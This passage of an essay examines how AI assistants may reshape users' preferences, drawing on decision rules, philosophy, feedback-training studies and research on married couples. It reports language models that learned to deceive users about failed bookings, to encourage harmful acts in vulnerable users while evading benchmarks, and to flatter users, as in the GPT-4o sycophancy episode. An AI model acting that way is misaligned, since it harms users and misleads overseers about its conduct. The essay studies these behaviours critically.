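**Privileged wants.** We could treat one version of the user as the right one, such as the person Bob would be if he were calm and fully informed. This gives good results if we pick well, but nobody has access to an idealised Bob, and choosing a real version means taking a side. The problem in Derek's case also arises here, because if we privilege his ambitious self, the assistant turns him into someone else.

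**Unanimous wants.** The last rule, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD, accepts a policy only if every version of the user finds it at least as good as inaction. Among the accepted policies, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without becoming worse for another. The idea comes from game theory, where a deal should leave no participant worse off than having no deal. Unlike the constrained rule, ParetoUD allows influence that all versions welcome.

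The unanimous rule's main fault is that it gives every version of the user a veto, including versions that only manipulation could produce. One of the less realistic examples suggests that the rule can also permit dubious methods. A man drinks too little water, and the assistant can get him to raise his target with either a mild or a stronger scare about dehydration. The rule selects the milder scare, a result that Carroll and colleagues mark as hard to assess.

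They then give the conspiracy example a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa. Her AI trainer can nudge her to work out, which she scores at −100, or leave her alone, which she scores at +10. Once energised, she scores being nudged at +100 and being left alone at −100. Many people would want the assistant to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no rule based only on the scores can do both, because Diana's scores are identical to Bob's.

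One could object that a fuller model would include whatever makes the two cases different. Carroll and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that anyone could collect all the relevant information. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change even though they have no theory of how to do it.

### Why a shorter horizon doesn't solve it

For present wants, Carroll and colleagues prove that influence pays in a broad class of cases if the horizon is long enough. Their theorem covers users with two cognitive states, where one particular action moves the user from the old state to the new one and nothing moves them back. Suppose the assistant can earn a higher average reward in the new state than it ever could in the old one, by some fixed margin. Then beyond a certain horizon, every best policy changes the user. The assistant bears the cost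 of the change once and collects the gain at every later step. If the change costs 100 points and brings in half a point a day, it pays for itself after 200 days. (Bob falls just outside the theorem, because he recovers when left alone, but the arithmetic works the same way.)

Years of use don't by themselves give an assistant a long horizon. If a company trains an assistant only to make its next reply score well, its horizon is one reply, however long Nora keeps using it. Training it on something like whether she renews her subscription could give it a longer horizon.

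Shortening the horizon removes some influence. A system that looks one step ahead ignores later gains, so it can't learn a plan that needs ten steps. But some influence is rewarded immediately. In the clickbait example, a sensational headline brings more reward than solid news today but leaves the reader disillusioned tomorrow. A one-step system picks the headline every time, while a system with a longer horizon learns that the later loss outweighs the gain. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. A short horizon prevents slow manipulation but also makes the system ignore slow damage, so the right length depends on which is the greater danger in a particular product.

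### What training on users' reactions has taught models

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether incentives like these change what a language model learns. The researchers had a small safety-trained Llama model talk to simulated users, played by other language models, who gave each conversation a thumbs up or down. They retrained the model on those ratings and repeated the cycle. The conversations lasted only one or two turns.

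In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging them. Within a few rounds, the model learned to do so. In another, the model learned to claim that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, the model learned to leave out the risks, and more users went ahead.

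The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users vulnerable in this way. The model learned to recognise them from details in their background and encouraged only them, giving everyone else suitable advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely changed. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying but began to talk people out of their trips, for example by mentioning the weather. Mixing in safety data, even as 75% of the total, barely changed the therapy chatbot's behaviour but improved its test scores.

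These experiments show how easily a model can learn to exploit people who reward the wrong thing. They are weaker evidence about changing what people want, because the researchers had written the weakness that the model exploited into most of the simulated users' profiles. The advice setting comes closest to showing such a change, since the model changed what users chose to do. The results also don't test the theorem about long horizons. When Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly.

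Later work used feedback from real people and found milder effects. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot to earn "Love" reactions. The most aggressively trained version overused "bye, sending love!", a phrase common in messages that had earned those reactions. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Nobody was harmed, but the model had learned to produce a sign of affection instead of whatever people had liked about the original messages.

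In a more serious case, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably helped weaken the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. A small group of users had tried the model before launch and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway and withdrew it within days. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

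In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promises to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That is a sensible response to a clickbait problem. But if "long-term satisfaction" means how pleased people are after a year, Nora's third year would count as a success, because she is very satisfied. This measure lengthens the horizon but still uses the user's present wants as the standard, and those are the conditions of the theorem.

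Companies can also use reactions more cautiously. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 versions. Trained annotators supplied the main reward by comparing how engaging replies were. The team considered users' own reactions too noisy for that role. It eventually kept only two predictions, whether the user would continue and whether they would give a thumbs up, to help select training examples. Seven of the eight versions it released increased engagement, one of them by 19.4% on a measure of depth. Each test lasted seven days, which was too short to reveal a gradual change in what users wanted.

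Approval seems to be a poor guide even when no training is involved. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, and that users preferred this. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort someone's beliefs, make value judgements for them or take over decisions that should reflect their values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got more thumbs up than average. Some people sent messages that Claude had written and later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues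 acknowledge that the high ratings might also reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else. Neither study followed people long enough to show that an assistant had changed their lasting preferences.

### A coach and a companion

Philosophers were arguing about changing selves long before chatbots existed. Two cases help to compare their views.

In the first case, Nora signs up for an AI coach and asks it to turn her into someone who runs before work. She tells it to ignore her excuses. For six weeks she resents its messages, and then she begins to look forward to the run.

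In the second, she talks to an AI companion every evening. It is always available and never objects to her staying in. Over two years, her friends call less often and she misses them less. She used to want a full social life and is now content without one.

Both cases could have the same payoffs as Bob's, in that the earlier Nora dislikes what the assistant does and the later Nora would hate it to stop. Most people will feel that the coach helped her and be less sure that the companion did.

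**Elster on adaptive preferences.** Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive when it has shrunk to fit what a person can get, through a process they didn't direct. He doesn't count deliberately training oneself to want something else. The coach therefore passes Elster's test, since Nora set out to change. The companion's case resembles the fable, because seeing friends became harder and she stopped wanting to.

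But adjusting to what one can get is often wise. A climber with ruined knees who learns to love gardening isn't fooling herself, and philosophers disagree about whether adaptive preferences are irrational. Nora's case is worse than the climber's because the companion may have helped to put her friends out of reach. The result of Elster's test depends on what happened in her mind, so it would be the same if her friends had moved abroad.

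**Paul on transformative experience.** L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about choices, such as having a child, that can teach people something they couldn't have known beforehand and also change what they care about. Paul argues that people can't make such choices in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and picking the one they would prefer, but that they can still choose based on whether they want to discover what the new life and new self would be like.

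Paul's account fits running before work, though it is a mild example. Nora can't know in advance what enjoying it is like, but she can decide that she wants to find out. The account barely applies to the companion because Nora never made that choice. She decided several hundred times to chat for half an hour, and no single evening was transformative.

**Pettigrew on choosing for changing selves.** Richard Pettigrew is more hopeful that such choices can be rational. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the person gives each past, present and future self a weight and picks the option with the highest weighted average. Let w be the weight on the reluctant Nora, with the rest on the keen one. Using Bob's payoffs, messages every morning average 100 − 200w per day, and no messages average 110w − 100. The two are equal when w is about 0.65, so the coach should send its messages unless the reluctant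 Nora gets more weight than that.

With the same payoffs, the companion has the same threshold as the coach. To approve of the coach and object to the companion, we would have to give the earlier Nora less than 65% of the weight in the coach's case and more in the companion's. Pettigrew's method allows that but doesn't supply a reason for the difference. Paul wasn't persuaded by the method, and Carroll and colleagues raise two further problems. If people reconsider the weights at every decision, their plans may become inconsistent. And each self's wants may already include a view on how much the other selves should count, as when natural Bob objects to becoming a happy conspiracy theorist.

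**Accounts of legitimate influence.** Other accounts judge influence by how the change came about. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off as judged by themselves afterwards. Nora approves of both assistants afterwards, so both pass this test. Pettigrew objected in 2022 that a manipulative nudge can produce the approval that excuses it, and proposed requiring approval both before and after the nudge. The unanimous rule extends this condition to long sequences of actions.

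Asking Nora both before and after separates the two cases better than any other test here. She endorsed the coach's plan when she signed up, and still does. Her bad temper at six in the morning needn't count against it, because Pettigrew asks for her overall judgement, which takes her other selves into account. The Nora who first opened the companion app would probably have been upset to learn how things would turn out. But nobody asked her then, and asking her now gives only the later Nora's answer.

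Some tests depend only on the method of influence. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes persuasion, in which people change their views for good reasons, from manipulation, which exploits vulnerabilities or conceals its purpose. The coach's purpose was open. If the company had trained the companion to keep lonely people talking and hadn't told them, that would be manipulation. If the drift was an accident, nobody had a purpose to conceal, but Nora has still lost touch with her friends.

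Sharma and colleagues ask whether people's judgements and actions are true to their own values, which they think each person must discover for themselves. They don't object to deference as such, so Nora can let a coach run her mornings. The companion would fail their test if she still valued close friendship but lived as if she didn't. But if that value has faded over the two years, the test no longer has a standard for judging how she lives.

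### Aligning to a trajectory

Instead of choosing one version of the user, some researchers propose to judge the whole path that a person takes. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that people form their preferences partly by interacting with the world, so an assistant can't avoid taking part. They also divide preferences into layers, from passing wants through goals and identity to values. The assistant may pursue its best estimate of the user's well-being, but only within five limits:

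- **Inner coherence:** it shouldn't create too much conflict between the layers.
- **Reflective endorsement:** at the end of the period, the user shouldn't regret too much of what happened.
- **Bounded influence:** the user's preferences shouldn't move too far or too fast from where they would be under some baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity:** factual errors behind the user's preferences shouldn't grow.
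- **Empowerment:** the less certain the assistant is about what the user wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Nora's companion would pass several of these tests. She endorses the result at the end, but relying on that endorsement has the same weakness as serving her final wants. She may even feel less inner conflict, because she has given up the goal that clashed with her evenings at home. The companion also never told her anything false. It could fail only on bounded influence and empowerment.

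Bounded influence uses the distance Δ(t) between the user's expected preferences at time t under the assistant and under the baseline. It requires the sum of Δ(t) over the whole period to stay within a budget B, and each Δ(t) to stay below a maximum. Kanwal and Tran describe the maximum as a limit on speed, but as written it limits the distance at any one time.

For a long-lived assistant, a fixed budget favours large temporary changes over modest lasting ones, even when the user asked for the lasting change. Suppose the coach moves Nora 20 points towards running and the change lasts. That change uses 20 points of budget every week, or 3,120 over three years, although her preference has not shifted since the first spring. A 60-point change that lasted a month would use only about 240.

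A different baseline could fix that. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human tutor might be the right baseline in education. If we compare Nora's coach with a human running coach, the gap may almost disappear. For the companion, the baseline could be no app at all or a friend who calls every evening, and whether the companion passes might depend on which we choose.

Chen and colleagues propose a similar approach for work, which they call interactive alignment. Existing methods reward a single output, such as a reply. They would reward the whole sequence of human and AI actions, and the score at each step would depend on everything before it. A coding assistant would score well if it and the developer produced correct code that others can maintain, and the developer still checked it properly. The assistant might pause to admit uncertainty, even if the developer would have preferred an instant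 answer. Chen and colleagues also want the pair to achieve more than either could alone.

This works best where people can check the result against something outside the user's preferences. They can test code by running it, but they have no such test for Nora's evenings. Rewarding whole sequences instead of single replies makes it possible to write down more answers, but someone still has to decide what makes a sequence good. Carroll and colleagues prove that any rule for scoring complete sequences, including all eight of theirs, can be written as an ordinary fixed reward if the description of each situation includes everything that has happened so far, so using such a reward doesn't settle which rule to choose.

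Kanwal and Tran leave open their limits' baseline, tolerances and measure of regret, and they acknowledge that these choices are partly moral. Doing nothing isn't a neutral baseline, because it may suit someone we want to protect from manipulation but not someone whose preferences already reflect an addiction.

The company could make these choices, but it has a commercial interest in the outcome. If Nora makes them instead, someone must decide when to ask her. If she decides when she signs up, the assistant may hold her to wishes that she would have outgrown. If she decides in the third year, the assistant will already have helped to shape her answer. The company could ask her both times and act only where the answers agree, but that is close to the unanimous rule, which permits nothing in Bob's and Derek's cases.

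## Do long-term couples come to want the same things?

The rules for judging a companion's influence matter only if a companion can change what someone wants. Nobody has followed users of assistants for many years, but researchers have followed couples for decades. Spouses talk every day, remember what the other likes and adjust to it. If thirty years of marriage hardly changed anyone's preferences, we should be more sceptical that three years with an app would change them.

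### Four ways for a couple to end up alike

Nora's parents, Ruth and Alan, have been married for thirty-five years, and both like to spend Friday evenings at home. Perhaps Alan used to go dancing and gradually came to prefer staying in, as Ruth did. That would be convergence, in which partners become more similar because one or both change towards the other.

A couple who both like to stay home on Friday evenings after thirty-five years of marriage may have been just as alike when they met at a chess club. They may also have spent their marriage in a village where the last bus leaves at seven, which would keep most people at home whoever they had married. And many couples who disagreed about how to spend their Fridays have divorced by then, so those still together may agree more than newlyweds do.

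Divorce can make couples' preferences appear to converge. Suppose half of 100 newly married couples agree on how to spend Fridays, and nobody ever changes their mind. If 10% of the couples who agree and 40% of those who disagree later separate, that leaves 45 couples who agree and 30 who disagree, so the share who agree rises from 50% to 60%. Similarity that comes from people choosing similar partners, or from dissimilar couples separating, is called selection.

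Couples are alike in many ways. *Evidence of correlations between human partners based on systematic reviews and meta-analyses* (Horwitz, Balbona and colleagues, 2023) combined 480 correlations between partners from 199 studies. A correlation of 0 means partners resemble each other no more than strangers do, and 1 means a perfect match. The average was 0.58 for political values, 0.56 for religiosity and 0.42 for how much people drink, but only 0.11 for neuroticism and 0.08 for extraversion. The researchers also examined 133 traits in up to 79,074 British couples and found only three significant negative correlations. The largest, −0.18, was for being a morning or an evening person. The data didn't allow the researchers to test how resemblance changes over time.

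Some of the resemblance exists before partners can influence each other. *Spouses' faces are similar but do not become more similar with time* (Tea-makorn and Kosinski, 2020) cites research showing that couples who met online had similar personalities and interests before they met.

Genetic data offer another way to separate the causes, because a spouse can't alter the variants someone was born with. If people with genetic variants for being tall tend to have tall partners, height itself probably plays a part in the match, and the similarity isn't just a by-product of, say, income. *Partner choice, confounding and trait convergence all contribute to phenotypic partner similarity* (Sjaarda and Kutalik, 2023) applied this method to 118 traits in 51,664 British couples and found such effects for 64 of them. For 40 traits, though, the ordinary correlation was larger than the genetic estimate,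 so shared circumstances may also contribute. Household income accounted for an average of 29.8% of the correlation between partners, and the age they left education for 11.6%.

The genetic method can't tell whether a trait affected the choice of partner or changed the partner afterwards, so Sjaarda and Kutalik compared couples who had lived at the same address for different lengths of time. None of the genetic estimates changed significantly with time together. Among the ordinary correlations, only those for body fat and a measure of lung function changed significantly, and both got weaker. The paper therefore provides little evidence for convergence, despite its title.

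### Similarity as the years pass

Mikhila Humbad and colleagues (2010) studied whether spouses' personalities become more alike, using 1,296 Minnesota couples married for an average of 19 years. MPR News (2010) reports that they found no apparent link between the length of a marriage and how similar the spouses were. Aggression was a possible exception. Humbad suggested that people with a violent partner may become violent in return, which would be more a reaction to the partner's behaviour than a taste acquired from them. The spouses weren't very alike on most personality traits to begin with. They had more in common on traditionalism, and Matthew McGue, another of the researchers, suggested to MinnPost that families function badly when parents disagree about how to raise children.

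*Only the congruent survive* (Rammstedt and Schupp, 2008) compared 6,909 German couples who had been married for different lengths of time. This kind of comparison can mislead because long-married couples are the ones who haven't divorced, so they could be more alike than newlyweds even if nobody had converged. They are also older and grew up in a different period.

It is better to follow the same couples over time, as Hammond and Sibley (2022) did with 171 couples in New Zealand, who answered questions about their well-being, personality, politics and religion once a year from 2015 to 2018. *Couples' well-being and sociopolitical attitudes change independently over time* (Manis, 2022) reports that partners were similar throughout, but each person's changes were unrelated to their partner's. In some couples, the partners' satisfaction with the economy moved in opposite directions.

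Miculka and Imhoff (2026), in *Dyadic Dynamic in Generalized Political Attitudes*, came to a similar conclusion about deeper political attitudes, such as a preference for hierarchy between groups or a readiness to believe in conspiracies. They surveyed one set of couples twice over two months and another twice over six. Partners resembled each other strongly in these attitudes and less in their broad values, where the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.36. They did not grow more alike in either set, and new couples were about as similar as established ones. But six months is a short time for convergence to appear, and there was little change of any kind in the second set, where individuals' political answers at the two dates correlated at about 0.8 or more.

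The longest follow-up studied faces rather than preferences. A 1987 study by Zajonc and colleagues had reported that spouses come to look alike, perhaps because they share meals and mimic each other's expressions, but it included only 12 couples. Tea-makorn and Kosinski collected photographs of 517 couples, taken around the time of the wedding and again 20 to 69 years later. Judges saw one spouse's face and ranked six others, including the other spouse's, from most to least similar. The real spouse's average rank was 2.75 at the time of the wedding, compared with 3.5 expected from guessing, and the resemblance was slightly weaker in later life. The couples had therefore looked alike from the start and hadn't converged. The study shows how a popular belief about marriage could rest on 12 couples for more than thirty years.

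Some couples may also converge while others drift apart, which an average would not show. Gonzaga and colleagues, in *Similarity, convergence, and relationship satisfaction in dating and married couples* (2007), followed newlyweds for a year. Couples whose personalities converged tended to be more satisfied with their relationship, and convergence in the partners' emotions accounted for the link. This doesn't establish whether convergence makes couples happier or the reverse. *Mechanisms creating homogamy in depressiveness in couples*, which followed couples in Czechia, reports no systematic convergence overall but slow convergence in two subgroups.

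Some similarities do seem to grow, mostly in health and habits:

- **Exercise.** In *An Extended Twin-Pedigree Study of Different Classes of Voluntary Exercise Behavior*, the correlation between partners' amounts of exercise was 0.19 in couples with an average age of 37 and 0.35 in their parents' generation. The researchers attribute the difference to living together, though the two generations may have differed from the start.
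- **Mental health.** *Non-random mating patterns within and across education and mental and somatic health* covers all Norwegians who became parents for the first time between 2016 and 2020. The typical correlation between partners' mental health conditions was 0.14 in records from five to ten years before the birth, and 0.25 in established couples.
- **Blood fats and weight.** *Genetic and environmental contribution to phenotypic resemblance between Iranian couples* describes correlations that tended to rise over fifteen years of follow-up in Tehran.

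People who eat the same meals can develop similar cholesterol levels without either of them influencing what the other wants. Poor housing or a sick child could likewise affect the mental health of both parents. In both examples, the similarity comes from shared household circumstances, which an assistant and its user don't have.

Nearly all of this research also begins after couples have been together for years. Humbad and colleagues acknowledged that spouses might converge earlier in marriage than the period their study covered, and the couples in Miculka and Imhoff's two samples had been together for an average of 6.6 and 12.6 years. If Alan gave up dancing in his first six months with Ruth, a study that recruited them in their tenth year would find that they both liked staying in, but it would miss the change in Alan.

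### Voting, drinking and television

Most of these studies measure traits or general attitudes, whereas an assistant deals mainly with preferences. Support for a political party is closer to a preference, and there is good evidence that partners influence each other's party support.

Fluit, Overall and colleagues (2025), in *Intimate Partners' Political Influence*, used ten annual waves of a New Zealand survey in which people rated six parties from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). They analysed 1,613 couples, who had been together for about 25 years on average. They estimated each person's usual level of support for each party, then tested whether one partner being above their usual level in one year predicted the other being above theirs the next year. People choosing partners with similar views can't easily produce this pattern, because lasting similarity is already part of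 each partner's usual level. The model also accounted for both partners' support rising or falling in the same year, as it might after a scandal.

The prediction held for all six parties and in both directions. When a man's support for the Labour Party was one point above its usual level, his partner's support tended to be about 0.10 points above its own usual level the following year. The effect of women on men was 0.07. The effects were largest for ACT, a libertarian party, at 0.27 for men on women and 0.18 for women on men. ACT was the only party for which men had significantly more influence than women.

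Fluit and colleagues suggest that small yearly changes like these could add up to meaningful shifts, but their model doesn't show that, because it assumes that each person's usual level stays fixed. Their estimates for Labour imply that if a man's support rises by one point and then fades at the normal rate, his partner's support is only 0.03 points above its usual level three years later. Even if his support stayed one point higher permanently, hers would settle only about 0.15 points above its usual level, or 0.47 points for ACT.

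The results might also overstate the influence. If a news story changes Alan's mind one year and Ruth's the next, Ruth's change will show up in the model as Alan's influence. The participants had also volunteered as couples and were mostly satisfied with their relationships, and such people may be more willing than others to adapt.

Neither partner had a detectable effect on how liberal or conservative the other considered themselves. Fluit and colleagues think this may be because couples talk about particular parties and issues more than about ideology. There may also have been less real change to pass on. Feeling unusually conservative one year barely predicted how someone would feel the next, so many of those changes could have been noise in the answers. Still, the pattern fits the distinction between a preference and a value. If it carries over to assistants, we should expect an assistant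 to affect which film Nora picks long before it affects how much she values security.

Hammond and Sibley also worked on this study, and their 2022 finding that partners change independently doesn't contradict it. The 2022 study had about a tenth as many couples and could have missed effects of this size. Two people can also affect each other's ups and downs around their usual levels for years without those levels getting any closer.

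In *A House Divided*, Yang, Olaru and colleagues (2025) studied 3,980 politically mixed couples in the Netherlands, Switzerland and Germany over 14 to 24 years and found that both partners generally moved toward each other's political views. People converged faster when their partner had started out less extreme. These couples had more room to converge than most, since partners usually agree about politics already.

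Part of this movement could be regression to the mean. Suppose a couple are normally three points apart, but one of them answers the first survey after a heated argument about taxes, and the gap that year is five. The larger gap makes them more likely to be classed as a politically mixed couple. By the next survey the gap is probably back to about three, so they seem to have converged although neither has persuaded the other. Regression to the mean mainly affects the change from the first survey to the second, so a gap that kept closing for twenty years would be much stronger evidence of influence.

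For everyday tastes, we mostly have to rely on evidence about habits. *Partners in Health* found that partners' weekly drinking correlated at 0.48 in an American sample and 0.50 in an English one, but that their genetic scores for drinking showed no significant similarity. This doesn't show that partners influenced each other's drinking, because the genetic scores are weak predictors, correlating at only 0.11 and 0.16 with what people actually drink. Even if the similarity came entirely from people choosing partners who drank about as much as they did, we would expect partners' scores to correlate at only about 0.01 (0.50 × 0.16²), which is very hard to detect.

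Television watching is the closest match to Nora's Fridays. It is one of three traits for which Sjaarda and Kutalik's genetic estimate was larger than the ordinary correlation, and they interpret this as partners influencing how much each other watches. However, their method would give the same result if keen viewers married each other. They left out diet, partly because sharing a household makes partners' diets so alike that the results are hard to interpret. Similar diets also may not reflect similar preferences, since someone may eat lentils only because their spouse cooks them.

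### Influence that doesn't look like change

Couples who don't converge may still be influencing each other. Suppose Ruth and Alan were equally fond of quiet evenings when they met. Alan would have become more sociable after he retired if he had been on his own, but with Ruth he stays as he was. A researcher who surveyed them every year would record no convergence, even though Ruth's influence kept Alan from changing, which is lock-in with a spouse in place of the assistant. As Tea-makorn and Kosinski note, most scholars have concluded that a shared life maintains couples' similarity rather than increasing it.

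A study of women who attended Bennington College, a liberal college in the United States, may show such an effect. As Fluit and colleagues summarise it, women from conservative families became more liberal as students and were still liberal decades later, but the change was smaller and sometimes reversed among those who married conservative men. Some of these women would have seemed not to have changed at all if they had not been compared with their classmates. Selection could play a part here too, since the women whom college had changed least may have been the most likely to marry a conservative.

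The finding that couples rarely converge is therefore weaker evidence against mutual shaping than it first appears. It is evidence against partners steadily making each other more alike, at least in personality, but we can infer much less from it about whether they keep each other from changing.

### How one partner moves the other

Partners do affect each other, both within minutes and over months. Davis and Rusbult (2001) studied what they called attitude alignment, the tendency of people in a relationship to change their attitudes so that they agree. In their experiments, partners shifted towards each other on issues where their disagreement had become apparent. They shifted more when an issue mattered a lot to their partner and little to them. For example, if Alan loves canal boat holidays and Ruth has no strong views on holidays, she will come to share his preference sooner than she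 will change her religion.

Fluit and colleagues describe two likely motives for agreeing. People feel more secure when someone close to them sees the world as they do, which psychologists call a shared reality, and they want to avoid arguments. Either motive can lead people to agree on a view without any good argument for it. Both depend on caring what the other person thinks.

Emotions can converge as well. Anderson, Keltner and John (2003) measured emotional responses in the laboratory and found that dating partners and college roommates became more similar over the course of a year. The person with less power in the relationship did more of the changing. Romance can't explain the convergence between roommates. Nguyen (2024), in *Intraindividual Variability in Personality Research*, tracked 138 couples at 35 moments over a week and found that partners were much more similar in how their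 moods and behaviour varied from moment to moment than in their lasting traits. Partners can thus share many ups and downs and still have quite different personalities.

Drigotas, Rusbult and colleagues described the Michelangelo phenomenon in 1999, in which a partner helps someone become the person they hoped to be. The name refers to Michelangelo's idea that a sculptor releases a figure already hidden in the stone. Suppose Nora has always wanted to be braver in company, and her boyfriend sees her as someone who tells good stories. He asks for one at dinner, she tells it well, and over time she becomes braver. Drigotas and colleagues found that people whose partners treated them this way moved closer to their ideal selves and had better relationships.

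This works much like a self-confirming loop, except that the boyfriend's picture of Nora matches what she wanted to become, whereas the assistant's picture came from three Fridays when she was tired. To tell which kind of shaping is happening, we would need to know what she hoped for before it began. A partner or an assistant can find this out by asking her, but not from a record of her choices.

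Spouses may be worse at keeping track of each other's preferences than we would expect. Scheibehenne, Mata and Todd (2011) asked couples to predict each other's preferences for foods, films and kitchen designs. Older couples, who had been together for about forty years on average, predicted less accurately than young couples who had been together for about two years. Because the two groups differed in both age and length of relationship, we can't tell which was the cause. Perhaps the older couples had stopped checking, or had learned each other's tastes decades earlier and missed later changes. In two further samples of couples, Nguyen found that partners often believed they were more alike than they were.

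An outdated idea of each other's tastes may do Ruth and Alan little harm. If Ruth still orders Alan the fish he liked in 1995, he can tell her he no longer likes it. But the result shows that people can spend decades together without learning exactly what the other wants, and that they can feel well matched even when they're wrong about it.

### What carries over to an assistant

Research on couples suggests that people who talk every day can influence each other's concrete preferences, but the effects are small and personalities mostly stay the same, even over decades. Applying this research to assistants is extrapolation, and several differences between assistants and human partners affect how well the findings apply.

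One difference is speed. An assistant with persistent memory can revise its notes after every conversation, while Ruth may be working from what Alan liked in 1995. In the loop model, faster updating makes the user less likely to change if the assistant's suggestions don't lean beyond its picture of the user, because the assistant does most of the adjusting, but more likely to change if they do. With the same tilt and susceptibility as before and no anchor, raising the tracking rate from 0.02 to 0.3 nearly doubles the user's weekly drift, from 0.05 to 0.09 points.

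An assistant also has no life comparable to a spouse's. Alan has friends, a job and a fondness for canal boats, and he would like Ruth to come along. An assistant has no such interests for Nora to share, and it isn't hurt when she disagrees, so she has less reason to give way to keep the peace, although some users may feel they ought to please it. She is therefore less likely to take on tastes quite unlike her own, but lock-in is more likely. A husband who is bored with staying in will eventually say so, and he brings home friends and invitations that Nora didn't ask for. An assistant that only adapts to her does neither, so a preference she would otherwise have outgrown may last longer.

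Unlike a spouse, an assistant is tuned by a company, which can adjust it to earn better ratings or longer conversations. Previous sections described how that can favour flattery and influence. This makes change in the user more likely, unless the company deliberately trains against it. A company can also push millions of users the same way at once, whereas Alan mostly influences only Ruth. Anderson, Keltner and John's finding that the partner with less power changes more may also apply here. If it does, how much Nora changes depends largely on whether she could easily do without the assistant and how much control she has over what it learns.

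Nora has some forms of control that spouses lack. She can tell the assistant to suggest concerts, delete the note about quiet evenings or switch to a competitor, all of which are much easier than changing or leaving a husband. This makes unwelcome change less likely, provided she notices it. But customising can also work against change she might have welcomed. If she sets the assistant to agree with her, she removes disagreements that might have led her to reconsider, so her current preferences are more likely to persist.

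Assistants are easy to leave, which also affects what we can learn from long-term users. People whose assistant keeps suggesting the wrong things will tend to stop using it, just as couples who want different things tend to separate. Those still using one after three years would then seem unusually well matched to their assistants, even if neither side had changed. To find out whether the assistant had shaped them, researchers would need to know what users wanted before they started and what happened to those who left.

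## Does repeated persuasion add up or fade?

In Fluit and colleagues' study, each year's influence between partners faded too quickly to add up to much. An assistant has many more chances to influence its user. If Nora's assistant makes one encouraging remark about quiet evenings each week, it will make 156 in three years. Their combined effect on her preferences depends on how much each remark shifts them and how much of that shift remains when the next one comes.

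Most research on this question deals with attitudes, meaning how favourably someone views a policy, a candidate or a brand. Attitudes often match preferences, but not always. Nora may think highly of live music and still choose a film over a concert. A change in her attitude is therefore only indirect evidence of what she will choose, and a change in her beliefs is even less direct evidence.

### Three possible courses

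Suppose each weekly remark moves Nora one point towards staying in, on the loop model's 0-to-100 scale. If the effects accumulate, she has moved 52 points after a year. If they decay completely before the next remark, she is never more than a point from where she started, even after three years. If they level off, she moves for a while and then stops.

Her preference can level off for two reasons. Later remarks may have less effect because she has heard them before. Or each remark may have as much effect as the first, while the effects of earlier remarks fade, until the amount lost each week equals the amount added. A chart of her preference could look the same in both cases, but if the assistant stopped making the remarks, her preference would stay where it was in the first case and drift back in the second.

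Robert Zajonc showed in 1968 that people come to like unfamiliar words and symbols more after seeing them repeatedly, even without hearing any argument in their favour. This mere exposure effect is the closest of the older findings on repetition to a change in preference, because it concerns liking. Repetition has a similar effect on beliefs, called the illusory truth effect. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino found in 1977 that people rated statements as more likely to be true if they had already encountered them in sessions weeks earlier.

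Repeating an argument has a different effect. Cacioppo and Petty (1979) played students the same persuasive message one, three or five times. Agreement rose and then fell, as students who had taken in the arguments began to argue back. Advertisers call this decline wear-out. An assistant can partly avoid it by rewording the same point each week. If the assistant just keeps mentioning soup and a novel without arguing for them, mere exposure is the better comparison.

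### How much of one conversation lasts

Early results suggested that the effects of AI persuasion could last. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 argue with people about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the drop was just as large two months later. But these were beliefs about facts, and the evidence supported the chatbot's position. Someone who has learned how a supposedly impossible event happened has little reason to go back to thinking it was impossible.

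Shifts in attitudes towards candidates faded more. In the election experiments that Lin, Czarnek and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, chatbots tried to persuade voters in the United States, Canada and Poland to support a candidate. About a third of the shift remained weeks later.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, followed people for longer. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with a chatbot or a person who argued for it. Some of the human persuaders were champion debaters or professional fundraisers. Compared with a non-political chat, talking to the AI immediately raised agreement by 12.9 points. When the researchers asked the same people again five to ten months later, 1.9 points remained. The human persuaders' effect fell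 from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

In another of their experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity, and those who had talked to the AI gave considerably more. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants a new chance to donate and detected no effect. Giving money is a choice, so this result bears more directly on preferences than the policy ratings do.

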